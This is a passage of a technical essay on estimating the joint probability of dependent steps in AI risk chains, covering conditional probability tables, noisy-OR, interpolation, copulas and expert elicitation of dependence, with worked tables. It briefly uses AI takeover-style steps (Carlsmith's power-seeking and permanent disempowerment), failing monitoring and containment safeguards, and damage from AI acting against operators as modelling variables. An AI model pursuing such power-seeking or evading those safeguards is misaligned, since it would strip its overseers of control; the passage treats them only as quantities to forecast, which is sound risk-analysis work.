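A two-state step with k two-state parents needs 2ᵏ entries, which is 8 for three parents, 64 for six and 1,024 for ten. Extra states make the table grow even faster. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) gives the example of a three-state node with three three-state parents, whose table has 81 entries. A fourth such parent raises this to 243. Each row adds up to 1, so a third of the entries follow from the others, which leaves 162 to judge.

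Calculating the total probability doesn't require full tables. If each of Carlsmith's six steps depended on all the earlier ones, the tables would have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 entries, but his total uses only the six entries for cases where every earlier step has happened. The other 57 are needed for different questions, such as how likely step 5 would be if step 2 failed.

People who build networks for practical use often need those answers, and filling in the tables is hard work. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes this work as a major obstacle in building a network for cancer treatment. In a study of British pollinators that Blomaard and colleagues reuse, the researchers had to limit each parent variable to two states so that ten experts could finish in time.

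### Ways to fill a table with fewer numbers

The simplest way to shrink a table is to drop arrows. Going from six two-state parents to three cuts a table from 64 entries to 8. This assumes that the dropped parents make no difference once the others are known. In the three-step network, dropping the arrow from step 2 to step 3 saves two entries but lowers the total from 0.194 to 0.172.

Merging parents that have the same effect can save work without losing much. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) describes a network of about 30 nodes for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. The expert thought that stress from waterlogged soil and stress from winter cold had the same effect on four other nodes. Replacing the two parents with one node for the worse of the two stresses cut each of those four nodes' tables to a third of its former size.

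Noisy-OR is a formula for an event with several possible causes. Each cause has a probability p of being enough to produce the event, and the formula assumes that this probability doesn't depend on which other causes are present. The event then fails to happen only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so its probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With noisy-OR, a table with n causes needs only n numbers, plus one for the chance that the event happens without any of them. In Henrion's network, three causes can lead to late growth in a tree: late pruning, late fertiliser and a warm autumn. The expert had filled in all eight rows of the table, but noisy-OR needs only four numbers. He put the probability at 0.1 with none of the causes, 0.6 with a warm autumn alone and 0.8 with late pruning alone. After correcting for the 0.1 included in every row, the formula gives 0.91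 for both together, close to his own answer of 0.9. For a symptom with more complicated causes, a version of the formula used 5 numbers instead of 18, with a largest error of 0.15.

Noisy-OR works well there because the causes act independently. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, which draws on defence problems, argues, however, that parents seldom act independently in the networks it considers. The evidence on how often the formula fits is mixed. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study in which a multi-state version fit up to half the tables well in two of three existing networks.

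Other methods can handle nodes with several ordered states, such as low, medium and high. In the ranked nodes method, experts give each parent a weight. The parents' combined score sets the centre of a bell curve for the child, cut off at the ends of the child's scale, and one more number sets the curve's width. Four three-state parents would need five numbers, four weights and a width, instead of the 243 entries. The method assumes that moving a parent up its scale always pushes the child in the same direction, and that the child's distribution has a single peak.

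Interpolation fills in a table from a few rows that experts judge directly. In InterBeta, experts judge two rows, one with every parent in its best state and one with every parent in its worst. The method fits a beta distribution to each and interpolates the rows between them, weighting the parents if the experts provide weights. This assumes that the remaining rows lie on a smooth path from worst to best. Functional interpolation requires experts to judge every combination of best and worst parent states, which is 16 of the 81 rows for four three-state parents. Most probability chains have two-state steps, for which those combinations are the whole table, so experts would still have to judge every row.

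The safeguards example shows what information the shortcuts can lose. When one safeguard fails, the last column uses the simple average of the best and worst rows.

| Which safeguards fail | Full table | Noisy-OR | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Monitoring only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Containment only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Noisy-OR fails to capture the danger when both safeguards are lost, and interpolation greatly exaggerates the danger when only one is lost. An estimator who suspects a threshold should estimate the probabilities in those rows directly.

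Blomaard and colleagues compared several methods by trying to rebuild tables that experts had already filled in. For the largest table, from a network about polar bears, InterBeta with parent weights needed 96% fewer numbers than the full table. The weights reduced its average error by nearly 30% compared with using the best and worst rows alone. These results probably overstate how accurate the method would be in practice, because the researchers chose the weights that best reproduced a table they already had, whereas an expert would have to guess the weights without seeing the table.

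### Networks in AI risk

Early network models of AI risk focused on the diagram. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk, building on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map covers paths to advanced AI, the speed of progress, the effects of safety research and how humanity might lose control. The team implemented it in Analytica, quantitative modeling software that could hold probability estimates. Getting those estimates was a separate task, and *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* asked readers for advice on how to do it. Another Analytica model, from 2023, started from Carlsmith's premises and used probability distributions to represent uncertainty about them.

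More recent work has estimated the numbers for narrower risks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built networks for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They split each attack into tactics, such as gaining access to a computer network and then moving through it, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every tactic does. Other nodes cover the number of attackers, how often each one tries and the damage from a successful attack. Together, the nodes give an expected annual loss.

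The probability of each tactic is conditional on success in the previous tactic and on a benchmark score, which records the hardest test task that the attacker's AI can complete:

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

Conditioning on the score accounts for some of the dependence between tactics, because a more capable AI helps with several of them. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on only the previous tactic gives the right overall probability, since an attack fails if any tactic does. That argument also requires that success at one tactic either imply success at all the earlier ones or make them irrelevant to the next. In the four-step example with a hidden condition, using only the previous step gives 0.5 × 0.68³ = 0.157, but the true total is 0.2056. A similar error could occur here if some targets have weak defences that make every tactic easier. An expert who imagines an attack that has succeeded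 at every tactic so far would avoid the problem, but the formula doesn't guarantee that experts will do this.

The networks also assume independence within a tactic. If either of two techniques would be enough, the model combines them as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which gives 0.75 when each works half the time. But if each works 80% of the time against weak defences and 20% against strong ones, and half of targets are weak, the probability that at least one works is 0.66. Murray and colleagues designed the networks to calculate the overall probability of success, and acknowledge that the networks have too few parameters for arbitrary questions, such as how likely one tactic is given success in another.

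Even with this design, one ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. Nine experts did this. For the other eight models, the team had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

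In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using networks to decide when an AI system's cyber risk has become intolerable, with phishing as their case study. The nodes would be conditional on factors such as the quality of AI-written attack material, and new test results or incidents would update the whole network. They argue that networks can give meaningful results when data are scarce. But if a network relies only on expert opinion, its output is no better supported than that opinion. They suggest several checks, including whether a network would have predicted later incidents from what was known beforehand.

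Krys, one of the SaferAI team, says that asking experts directly how large the risk is wouldn't show which factors it comes from, and that an explicit network makes it clear where people disagree. Those are good reasons to build a network even if its total is no more accurate than a direct forecast, but they aren't evidence that it is more accurate. Krys agrees that it would be interesting to compare the two.

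### How the tables go wrong

**Rows end up too alike.** An estimator may start from the row they just wrote and adjust too little for the next. Suppose someone writes 0.6 and 0.4 for step 1 in the three-step network, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The marginal probability is still 0.5, so comparing it with an earlier estimate won't reveal the mistake. But the total falls from 0.194 to 0.168, because smaller differences between rows mean weaker dependence. One of the experts in the ransomware study gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI capability. The expert may believe that capability makes no difference, or may have copied the number down the column.

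Seeing all the rows together can also create differences between the estimates for each row. Human experts in that study gave steadily higher estimates of total risk as the AI's tasks got harder, while the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell. Murray and colleagues suggest that showing people all the tasks at once may have encouraged them to give rising estimates.

Tables can also look more precise than the judgements behind them. Henrion's expert began with phrases such as "a toss-up" and then mostly chose from 13 round numbers. Henrion shows that an error in the probability of one cause usually gets smaller as it passes along a chain of uncertain links. In the three-step network, an error of 0.1 in the probability that alignment is hard changes the probability of step 3 by only 0.02. But errors in the same direction compound in the total. If the entries for all three steps under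 hard alignment should each be a tenth higher, the correct total is 0.252 rather than 0.194.

Small errors matter most when the evidence conflicts. In the apple network, the weather records made cold damage in the region 95% likely, but nobody had reported any. The expert thought real damage would go unreported only 2.5% of the time, which lowered the probability of damage to 33%. If he had said 10%, the result would have been 67%. An estimator should therefore try several values for any entry close to 0 or 1 before relying on the result. Readers often can't tell how much care went into such entries. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* found that only half of the reviewed networks with expert-judged probabilities came with a description of how the experts gave them.

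**Missing arrows are harder to notice than bad numbers**, because there is no entry to question. Henrion's expert first drew arrows from records of cold winters to cold damage in the orchard and to reports of damage in the region. He later realised that the reports would still tell him something about the orchard even if he knew the weather records. Adding a missing node for actual cold damage in the region restored conditional independence. One link missing from the cyberattack networks runs from attackers' use of AI to improved defences. Murray and colleagues left it out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but the omission will matter more as defenders catch up.

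## Join the steps with a copula

An estimator may know that several steps tend to happen together but be unable to name the cause or fill in a table row by row. With only a marginal probability for each step and a rough idea of how strongly the steps go together, they can use a copula to combine the separate distributions into a joint one.

The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that this is always possible. Sklar's theorem states that for any joint distribution F of n quantities there is a copula C such that

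F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Here Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the chance that quantity i is at or below xᵢ, and F is the chance that every quantity is at or below its own x. The separate distributions F₁ to Fₙ describe the quantities one at a time, and C describes all the dependence between them. Conversely, any copula combined with any separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution.

A copula C takes the marginal probabilities of a chain's steps and returns the probability that every step occurs, C(p₁, …, pₙ). If the steps are independent, C multiplies the marginal probabilities. The largest possible copula returns the smallest marginal probability, which is the Fréchet upper limit.

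### Steps as hidden scores that cross a threshold

A step either happens or doesn't, so it has no scale on which to measure a correlation. The threshold model provides a scale by giving each step a hidden score. Each score follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a step happens if its score is at or below a threshold. If Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal score is at or below x, the threshold for a step with probability pᵢ is Φ⁻¹(pᵢ). The threshold is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and −1.28 for 0.1.

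In the one-factor Gaussian copula, each score is part shared and part its own:

Xᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

Z is the same for every step, each εᵢ belongs to one step, and all of them are independent standard normal draws. Any two scores then have correlation ρ. Once we know that Z = z, the steps are independent, and step i happens if εᵢ is at or below (Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − √ρ z)/√(1 − ρ). The total is the product of those probabilities, averaged over z:

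total = ∫ Φ((Φ⁻¹(p₁) − √ρ z)/√(1 − ρ)) × … × Φ((Φ⁻¹(pₙ) − √ρ z)/√(1 − ρ)) φ(z) dz

where φ is the height of the bell curve at z. Credit-rating models used the same formula for pools of loans. A spreadsheet can do the integral by adding up the integrand at, say, every half unit of z from −5 to 5 and multiplying by 0.5.

| Correlation between hidden scores (ρ) | Four steps at 0.5 | Four steps at 0.1 |
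|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.126 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.0091 |
| 0.75 | 0.291 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

The probability of the whole chain rises from the product of the marginals to the Fréchet upper bound as ρ goes from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0.5, it is about 3 times the product for the likelier steps and 91 times for the unlikely ones.

The correlation between the scores, ρ, is higher than the correlation between the steps. When ρ is 0.5, two steps that each have probability 0.5 have a correlation of 0.33, and two steps that each have probability 0.1 have a correlation of 0.25. Someone who calculates a correlation from records of which steps happened has to convert it before entering it as ρ.

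The factor can also affect some steps more than others, or in the opposite direction. We then replace √ρ with a separate weight aᵢ for each step, and √(1 − ρ) with √(1 − aᵢ²), so that scores i and j have correlation aᵢaⱼ. A lemma in *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025), a geometry paper, gives an equivalent integral with a different threshold and sign for each variable. A negative weight could represent the story in which hard alignment makes developers less likely to deploy their systems, because the danger is visible. For three steps with probability 0.5, the total has an exact formula, which Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, derive from earlier work:

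total = 1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁₂ + arcsin ρ₁₃ + arcsin ρ₂₃)/(4π)

If every pair of scores has correlation 0.5, the chain's probability is 1/4, double the 1/8 it would be if the steps were independent. Reversing the sign of one step's weight changes two of the three correlations to −0.5 and lowers the chain's probability to 1/12.

### An exact case

Pinasco and colleagues write that no general closed formula is known for four or more steps. But when every step has probability 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, the probability that all n steps hold is exactly 1/(n + 1), which can be proved without integration.

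1. The thresholds are all 0, so step i happens if √0.5 Z + √0.5 εᵢ ≤ 0.
2. Dividing by √0.5 and rearranging, step i happens if εᵢ ≤ −Z.
3. All n steps happen if −Z is at least as large as every one of ε₁, …, εₙ.
4. The bell curve is symmetric, so −Z has the same distribution as Z. It and the n values of εᵢ are therefore n + 1 independent draws from one distribution.
5. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that −Z is the largest is 1/(n + 1).

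*On the Exceedances of Exchangeable Random Variables* (Iyengar, 2021) uses this argument to prove the more general result that the number of steps that happen is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. With four steps, there is a 20% chance each of none, one, two, three and four happening. The result holds for any symmetric distribution with a continuous density, because the proof doesn't use the exact shape of the bell curve. Intermediate numbers of steps are the most likely when ρ is below 0.5, while all or none of the steps happening are the most likely outcomes when ρ is above 0.5.

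The total of 1/(n + 1) is the same as for steps that share one unknown probability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The totals match because, given Z = z, each step in the exact case has probability Φ(−z), and Φ(−Z) is uniform between 0 and 1 when Z is standard normal. A one-factor copula is therefore a latent-factor model in another notation, with Z as the factor and ρ as its strength, but it doesn't specify what Z represents.

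For long chains, the total shrinks much more slowly than it would if the steps were independent. Pinasco and colleagues prove that for n steps with probability 0.5, the total is roughly proportional to n to the power 1 − 1/ρ, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of steps cuts the total to about an eighth if ρ is 0.25 and to about half if ρ is 0.5. With independent steps, going from 10 to 20 would divide the total by 1,024.

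### Joining estimates instead of events

People also use copulas to represent dependence between estimates, which is a different calculation. Iskandar, for example, uses one to join the uncertain inputs of a decision model. In a chain, this kind of copula would join the ranges or distributions that an estimator gives for the step probabilities, instead of the steps themselves.

A correlation of 0.5 has very different effects in the two uses. Suppose an estimator thinks each of four steps has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely. Joining the four estimates with a Gaussian copula and a ρ of 0.5 gives a total of about 0.065, barely above the 0.0625 that independence gives. Even perfectly correlated estimates give only 0.0675. Joining the four events with the same ρ gives 0.20.

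If the steps share a cause, correlating only the estimates gives a total about three times too low. Narrower ranges make this worse, and with exact probabilities the copula has nothing to join. If the events are independent and only the estimator's errors are correlated, correlating the events gives a total about three times too high. Correlating the events with a ρ of 0.5 gives the same total as perfectly correlating estimates that range from 0 to 1.

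Some chains need both. The traveller who takes a bus and a ferry got the two probabilities from an optimistic friend, and wind can stop the bus and the ferry on the same day. The table shows the chance of getting across, with ρ set to 0.5 in the cases that include the effect of wind.

| What the traveller believes about the probabilities | Services fail independently | Wind links the services |
|---|---|---|
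| Both run 70% of the time | 0.49 | 0.557 |
| Both run 90% of the time or both run 50%, equally likely | 0.53 | 0.583 |

We get the last figure by applying the event copula separately to the 90% and 50% cases and averaging the results. The ρ here has to describe the wind alone. If we chose ρ to match an overall judgement of how likely both services are to run, we would count the friend's errors twice.

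### How copula families differ in the tails

Many functions satisfy the definition of a copula, and the best-known families differ mainly in how they treat extremes. Tail dependence is the tendency of two quantities to take extreme values together. For low values, it is the limit of

P(second quantity is in its lowest share u | first quantity is in its lowest share u)

as u shrinks to zero. A Gaussian copula has a limit of 0 for any ρ below 1, so extreme values become nearly unrelated if we look far enough into the tail.

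A t copula starts with the same correlated scores and divides all of them by one shared random quantity. When that quantity is small, every score moves away from zero, so extreme scores tend to occur together. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how much the shared quantity varies, and fewer degrees give heavier tails. With 4 degrees of freedom and a ρ of 0.5, the tail dependence is about 0.25 in each tail.

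The Clayton copula has tail dependence only among low values, and the Gumbel copula only among high ones. The Clayton formula is short enough to use by hand:

C(p₁, …, pₙ) = (p₁^−θ + … + pₙ^−θ − (n − 1))^(−1/θ)

where a larger θ means stronger dependence. With θ = 1 and every p at 0.5, this also gives 1/(n + 1).

The next table compares the copula families for two steps with equal probabilities. In each column, the strength of the dependence is set so that both steps happen with probability 1/3 when each has probability 0.5.

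| Probability of each step | Independent | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | t with 4 degrees of freedom, ρ = 0.5 | Clayton | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.0029 | 0.0050 | 0.0007 |

When each step has a probability of 0.5, the t and Gaussian copulas give the same joint probability, because the threshold is zero and the t copula divides the Gaussian scores by a positive number, which doesn't change their signs. When each step has a probability of 0.01, the largest joint probability is more than seven times the smallest. If one step happens, the other has a 50% chance under the Clayton copula, 29% under the t, 13% under the Gaussian and 7% under the Gumbel.

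The Clayton copula gives the highest totals for unlikely steps only because we count a step as happening when its score is low. If steps happened when their scores were high, the Gumbel copula would make unlikely steps cluster instead. An analyst who uses either copula from a software package has to check which tail corresponds to a step happening.

*On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* (Haas, 1999) found that the method used to correlate a model's inputs can substantially change its output. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) traces several common errors to the assumption that rules for normal and similar distributions hold for all others. One is the belief that the variables' separate distributions and their correlation determine the joint distribution. The last row of the table shows how much the joint distribution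 can still vary when those are fixed.

The ordinary Clayton and Gumbel copulas have one setting for every pair of steps, even when some pairs are more closely linked than others. A Gaussian or t copula can have a different correlation for each pair, but it gives every pair the same kind of tail. A vine copula removes both limits by building the joint distribution out of two-variable copulas. Some of these join pairs of quantities directly, and others join pairs after conditioning on one or more of the rest. Four steps need six pair copulas, each with its own family and strength, which is far more detail than most estimators can justify for events that have never happened.

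### Only the values at the thresholds matter

A copula is defined for every combination of inputs between 0 and 1, but a chain of yes-or-no steps uses very few of them. The total is the single value C(p₁, …, pₙ), so two copulas that agree there give the same total however much they differ elsewhere. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) explains that the copula in Sklar's theorem is unique if the quantities are continuous, but for discrete quantities it is unique only at the values their cumulative distributions take. Even with unlimited records of whether two steps happened, we couldn't tell whether a Gaussian or a Clayton copula had produced them.

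The choice of family therefore matters most when an estimator sets the strength of dependence at one probability and uses it at another. Suppose we set the Gaussian, Clayton and Gumbel copulas to agree on pairs of steps at 0.5, as in the table, and then apply them to four steps at 0.1. The probabilities that all four steps happen are then 0.009, 0.027 and 0.003. If we instead judge that two of the 0.1 steps both happen with probability 0.032, and set each copula to match that, the results are 0.009, 0.009 and 0.006. Judging one pair at the steps' actual probabilities removes most of the disagreement.

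The same method works well on the running example, where four steps, each with probability 0.5, share a hidden condition and each pair has a joint probability of 0.34. Gaussian and Clayton copulas matched to that joint probability give a total of about 0.21, and a Gumbel copula gives about 0.19, compared with the true total of 0.2056. They come close at these probabilities even though none of them models the hidden condition, which is whether the problem is hard or easy.

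### Copulas in decision analysis and AI risk

Clemen and Reilly recommend the Gaussian copula to decision analysts because it needs only each quantity's distribution and a correlation for each pair. In their example, the owner of a small airline is deciding whether to buy a used aircraft. The uncertain quantities are the ticket price, the hours flown, the share of seats filled and the operating cost. Hours flown tend to be lower when ticket prices are higher (rank correlation −0.5) and higher when planes are fuller (rank correlation 0.5).

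Expected profit was almost the same with the copula ($12,417) as under independence ($12,426), but assuming independence made the standard deviation about 17% too large, at $23,628 instead of $20,206. Dependence can also change the average. In a search over other possible sets of correlations, expected profit ranged from $6,552 to $22,049. Moving the four nonzero correlations by 0.25 in either direction had a smaller effect, with half of the resulting averages within 7% of the original. The total of a chain is more sensitive to dependence than this, because it is the average of a product, and positive correlations all move that average in the same direction.

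*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies copulas to processes that use AI at several stages. Data on AI failures are scarce, so Perrier proposes borrowing distributions from similar technologies and adjusting them, for instance by adding a small chance of an extreme failure. The example is a made-up delivery business whose three stages are forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. A Gaussian copula joins the forecast error, picking time and delivery time.

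| | No AI | AI at some stages | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average combined result | 12.97 | 10.86 | 11.83 |
| Chance of exceeding 30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | 50.45 | 44.82 | 63.09 |

With AI at every stage, bad days are less frequent, but the worst ones are more severe. This follows largely from the assumptions that each AI stage ordinarily performs better but has about a 2% chance of drawing from a separate failure distribution. The comparison also can't show how much dependence matters, because the distributions change from column to column and Perrier reports neither correlations nor a version with independent stages. The combined result seems to add a percentage forecast error to two lengths of time, so a negative error can cancel out a delay.

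The choice of copula deserves more attention here than Perrier gives it. Perrier is concerned, among other things, that AI failures at different stages could be linked, but a Gaussian copula makes the most extreme results nearly independent. A t copula would be a natural alternative to test. For components that are either working or failed, Perrier suggests a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends on the current one. The steps in a probability chain are closer to these two-state components.

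Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2025), in *Use of copula functions in error assessment*, write down the error from wrongly assuming independence. For a system that works only if every component does, the relative error is

(C(p₁, …, pₙ) − p₁ × … × pₙ) / (p₁ × … × pₙ)

where each p is the chance that a component is still working. They have a matching formula for systems that need only one working component. For the running example, the first formula gives 2.29 and the second gives −0.15, so the same dependence does far less damage when one event is enough.

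Under the formula, the error also grows as components age and become less likely to still be working. With two components and a Gaussian copula at a ρ of 0.5, the true probability that both work is 3% higher than the figure that assumes independence when each has a 90% chance of working, 33% higher at 50%, and more than three times as high at 10%. The choice of copula family can limit the size of the error. The Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern copula, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider, can represent only weak dependence. When two steps each have a probability of 0.5, it can't give a joint probability above 0.3125, so it couldn't reproduce the 0.34 in the running example.

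### When to choose a copula over a factor or a table

A copula needs fewer numbers than a full set of tables. Six steps take 63 table entries if each step depends on all the earlier ones. A Gaussian copula takes only 6 marginal probabilities and 15 correlations, and a single ρ can replace the 15 correlations if one value will do for every pair. But the correlations have to be compatible. Three scores can't all have correlation −0.6 with each other, because −0.5 is the lowest value that all three pairs can share.

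Despite the saving, a copula leaves out what the estimator knows about causes. In the three-step AI chain, accounting for alignment difficulty raised the total from 0.12 to 0.172. A one-factor copula with a ρ of about 0.23 gives nearly the same total, but it can't be used to estimate what would happen if alignment turned out to be easy, or if a law forced developers to wait for a test. It is also easier to argue about whether hard alignment makes a test harder to build than about whether ρ should be 0.23 or 0.4.

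Clemen and Reilly leave open whether copulas suit discrete events. They think conditional probabilities are probably better when experts reason from causes and each event has only a few possible outcomes. In a nuclear reactor, for instance, an expert would probably judge how likely the containment vessel is to fail given which other systems have failed. But the expert might find it more convenient to give each of those other systems a failure probability and a correlation with the rest. Using both methods seems sensible for AI risk too, with tables of conditional probabilities for the steps that cause one another and a copula for a group of similar safeguards.

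A Gaussian copula won't work for some chains. Carlsmith's fifth step, permanent disempowerment, more or less requires his fourth, high-impact power-seeking. With any ρ below 1, the copula would assign some probability to the fifth step happening without the fourth. A copula also needs marginal probabilities, and his published ones are conditional.

Copulas are most useful when the steps depend on continuous quantities, such as the dates of technical milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. A single copula for the two dates gives consistent answers for every deadline, whereas a table would need new entries for each one. With a Gaussian copula and a ρ of 0.5, the chance that both arrive is 3.2% by 2030 and 33% by 2040. The choice of copula family matters more here than in an ordinary chain, because the forecaster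 uses the copula at more than one point. A Clayton copula that gives the same answer for 2040 puts the chance for 2030 at 5.3%. If the forecaster has no reason to prefer either family, Iskandar would fall back on bounds that allow any dependence, which here are 0 to 10% for 2030 and 0 to 50% for 2040.

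## Ask experts how strongly the steps depend on each other

A copula needs at least one number for the strength of dependence, and a conditional probability table needs several. When the steps have never happened, these numbers have to come from people's judgement. Analysts call getting these judgements elicitation, and they understand it much better for single quantities than for the links between them. One reason elicitation isn't routine in statistical modelling, according to Mikkola, Martin and colleagues in *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), is that some methods can only handle a model's quantities one at a time. Werner, Bedford and colleagues carried out the fullest survey of questions about dependence in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (2017), and found 53 case studies that had put such questions to experts.

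### Seven questions about one pair of quantities

Suppose an analyst asks an expert about two quantities. The first, automation, is the share of AI research work that AI systems can do without human help at the end of 2030. The second, damage, is the worldwide cost in 2031 of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. The expert has already given medians of 60% for automation and $10 billion for damage. The expert's 90th percentiles, which each quantity has a 10% chance of exceeding, are 90% for automation and $200 billion for damage.

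The table gives one wording for each type of question. The last column shows the answers of an expert whose beliefs fit a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5.

| Type of question | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | "On a scale from −1 to 1, what is the rank correlation between automation and damage?" | 0.48 |
| Verbal scale | "How are automation and damage related, from 1 (very strong negative relationship) through 4 (no relationship) to 7 (very strong positive relationship)?" | Between 5 and 6 |
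| Conditional probability | "You learn that automation is exactly 90%. What is the probability that damage is above $10 billion?" | 0.77 |
| Conditional exceedance probability | "You learn that automation is above 60%. What is the probability that damage is above $10 billion?" | 0.67 |
| Joint probability | "What is the probability that automation is above 60% and damage is above $10 billion?" | 0.33 |
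| Conditional quantile | "You learn that automation is at your 90th percentile. At what percentile of your own distribution do you expect damage to be?" | 69th |
| Concordance | "Imagine two futures that unfold separately from today. Automation is higher in the first. What is the probability that damage is higher in the first too?" | 0.67 |

The wording says "you learn" instead of "assume" because the answer has to include what the first quantity reveals about the world.

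A rank correlation compares the orderings of two quantities, so it doesn't matter that damage is in dollars and has a few enormous possible values. But the expert needs to know what a correlation of 0.48 looks like. The verbal scale avoids this, but it is coarse. Werner and colleagues describe a seven-point version that analysts convert to a rank correlation by subtracting 4 and dividing by 3. An expert can therefore choose 5, which means 0.33, or 6, which means 0.67, but nothing in between.

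The conditional probability question specifies an exact level of automation, while the exceedance question specifies only a minimum. The exact version may be easier to answer because the expert pictures one level of automation instead of every level from 60% upwards. But the exceedance question is closer to what the analyst needs for a chain of yes-or-no steps. For example, one step might happen whenever automation passes 90%, and the next whenever damage passes $200 billion. The analyst should then ask about those thresholds, because an answer at the medians doesn't determine the conditional probability at higher levels. The Gaussian, t, Clayton and Gumbel copulas compared earlier all give a conditional probability of 0.67 at the medians, but they give values from 0.26 to 0.53 when each event has a probability of 0.1.

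People tend to overestimate joint probabilities, although asking for them looks like the most direct way to get a chain's total. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that experience with the separate events made people's estimates track the correct joint probabilities more closely but didn't stop them from being too high. This makes dependence harder to measure. An expert who answers 0.33 may believe that the two quantities go together, or may believe that the quantities are independent and have overestimated the joint probability of 0.25.

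In the conditional quantile question, "expect" can mean the median or the average. With a ρ of 0.5, the expert's new median for damage would be at the 74th percentile of the original distribution, but the average percentile would be the 69th. The average is lower because percentiles can't go above 100, so low values affect it more than high ones. If the expert gives the median and the analyst treats it as the average, the rank correlation comes out at about 0.60 instead of 0.48.

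Concordance works best when there is a population to draw from. In Clemen and Reilly's example, the expert is told which of two randomly chosen men weighs less and judges whether he is also shorter. It is much harder to apply the method to a single endangered population of tree frogs, because the expert has to imagine a second population with its own size and temperature. Clemen and Reilly think the method may be less useful for one-off events, which most steps in an AI risk chain are. Asking about two AI companies instead of two futures would be easier, but it would measure the correlation between automation and damage across companies. That correlation could be negative even if more automation makes damage more likely for the world, because companies that automate more of their research might also have better safety teams.

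### Convert the answers to a common scale

Under a Gaussian copula, every answer in the table can be turned into the ρ between the hidden scores. Let q be the conditional exceedance probability at the medians. Then

q = P(Y above its median | X above its median) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

ρ = sin(π(q − 1/2))

where the angles are in radians. An answer of 0.67 gives a ρ of 0.5, and 0.75 gives 0.71. The joint probability that both quantities are above their medians is q/2.

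There are two common rank correlations. Spearman's coefficient, ρₛ, is the ordinary correlation between the two quantities' percentiles. Kendall's coefficient, τ, is the probability that two random cases are in the same order on both quantities, minus the probability that they are in opposite orders. If c is the answer to the concordance question, τ = 2c − 1. For a Gaussian copula,

ρₛ = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), so ρ = 2 sin(πρₛ/6)

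τ = (2/π) arcsin(ρ), so ρ = sin(πτ/2)

For the conditional quantile question, Clemen and Reilly use a straight line:

expected percentile of Y = 0.5 + ρₛ × (percentile of X − 0.5)

with percentiles written as numbers from 0 to 1. With a Gaussian copula, the line is accurate to within one percentage point when X is at its 90th percentile, as in this comparison.

| ρ | Spearman | Kendall | Exceedance at the medians, or concordance | Both above their medians | Expected percentile of Y when X is at its 90th |
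|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.48 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 31st |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50th |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 59th |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 69th |
| 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 77th |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 85th |

Under a Gaussian copula, the exceedance and concordance questions have the same answer, so an expert who answers 0.67 to the first and 0.80 to the second has given answers that don't fit one. The copula may be wrong, or the expert may have found one of the questions confusing. The table also shows that raising the exceedance probability from 0.67 to 0.75 raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.71, and few people could explain why their answer should be 0.75 and not 0.67.

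### What the experiments found

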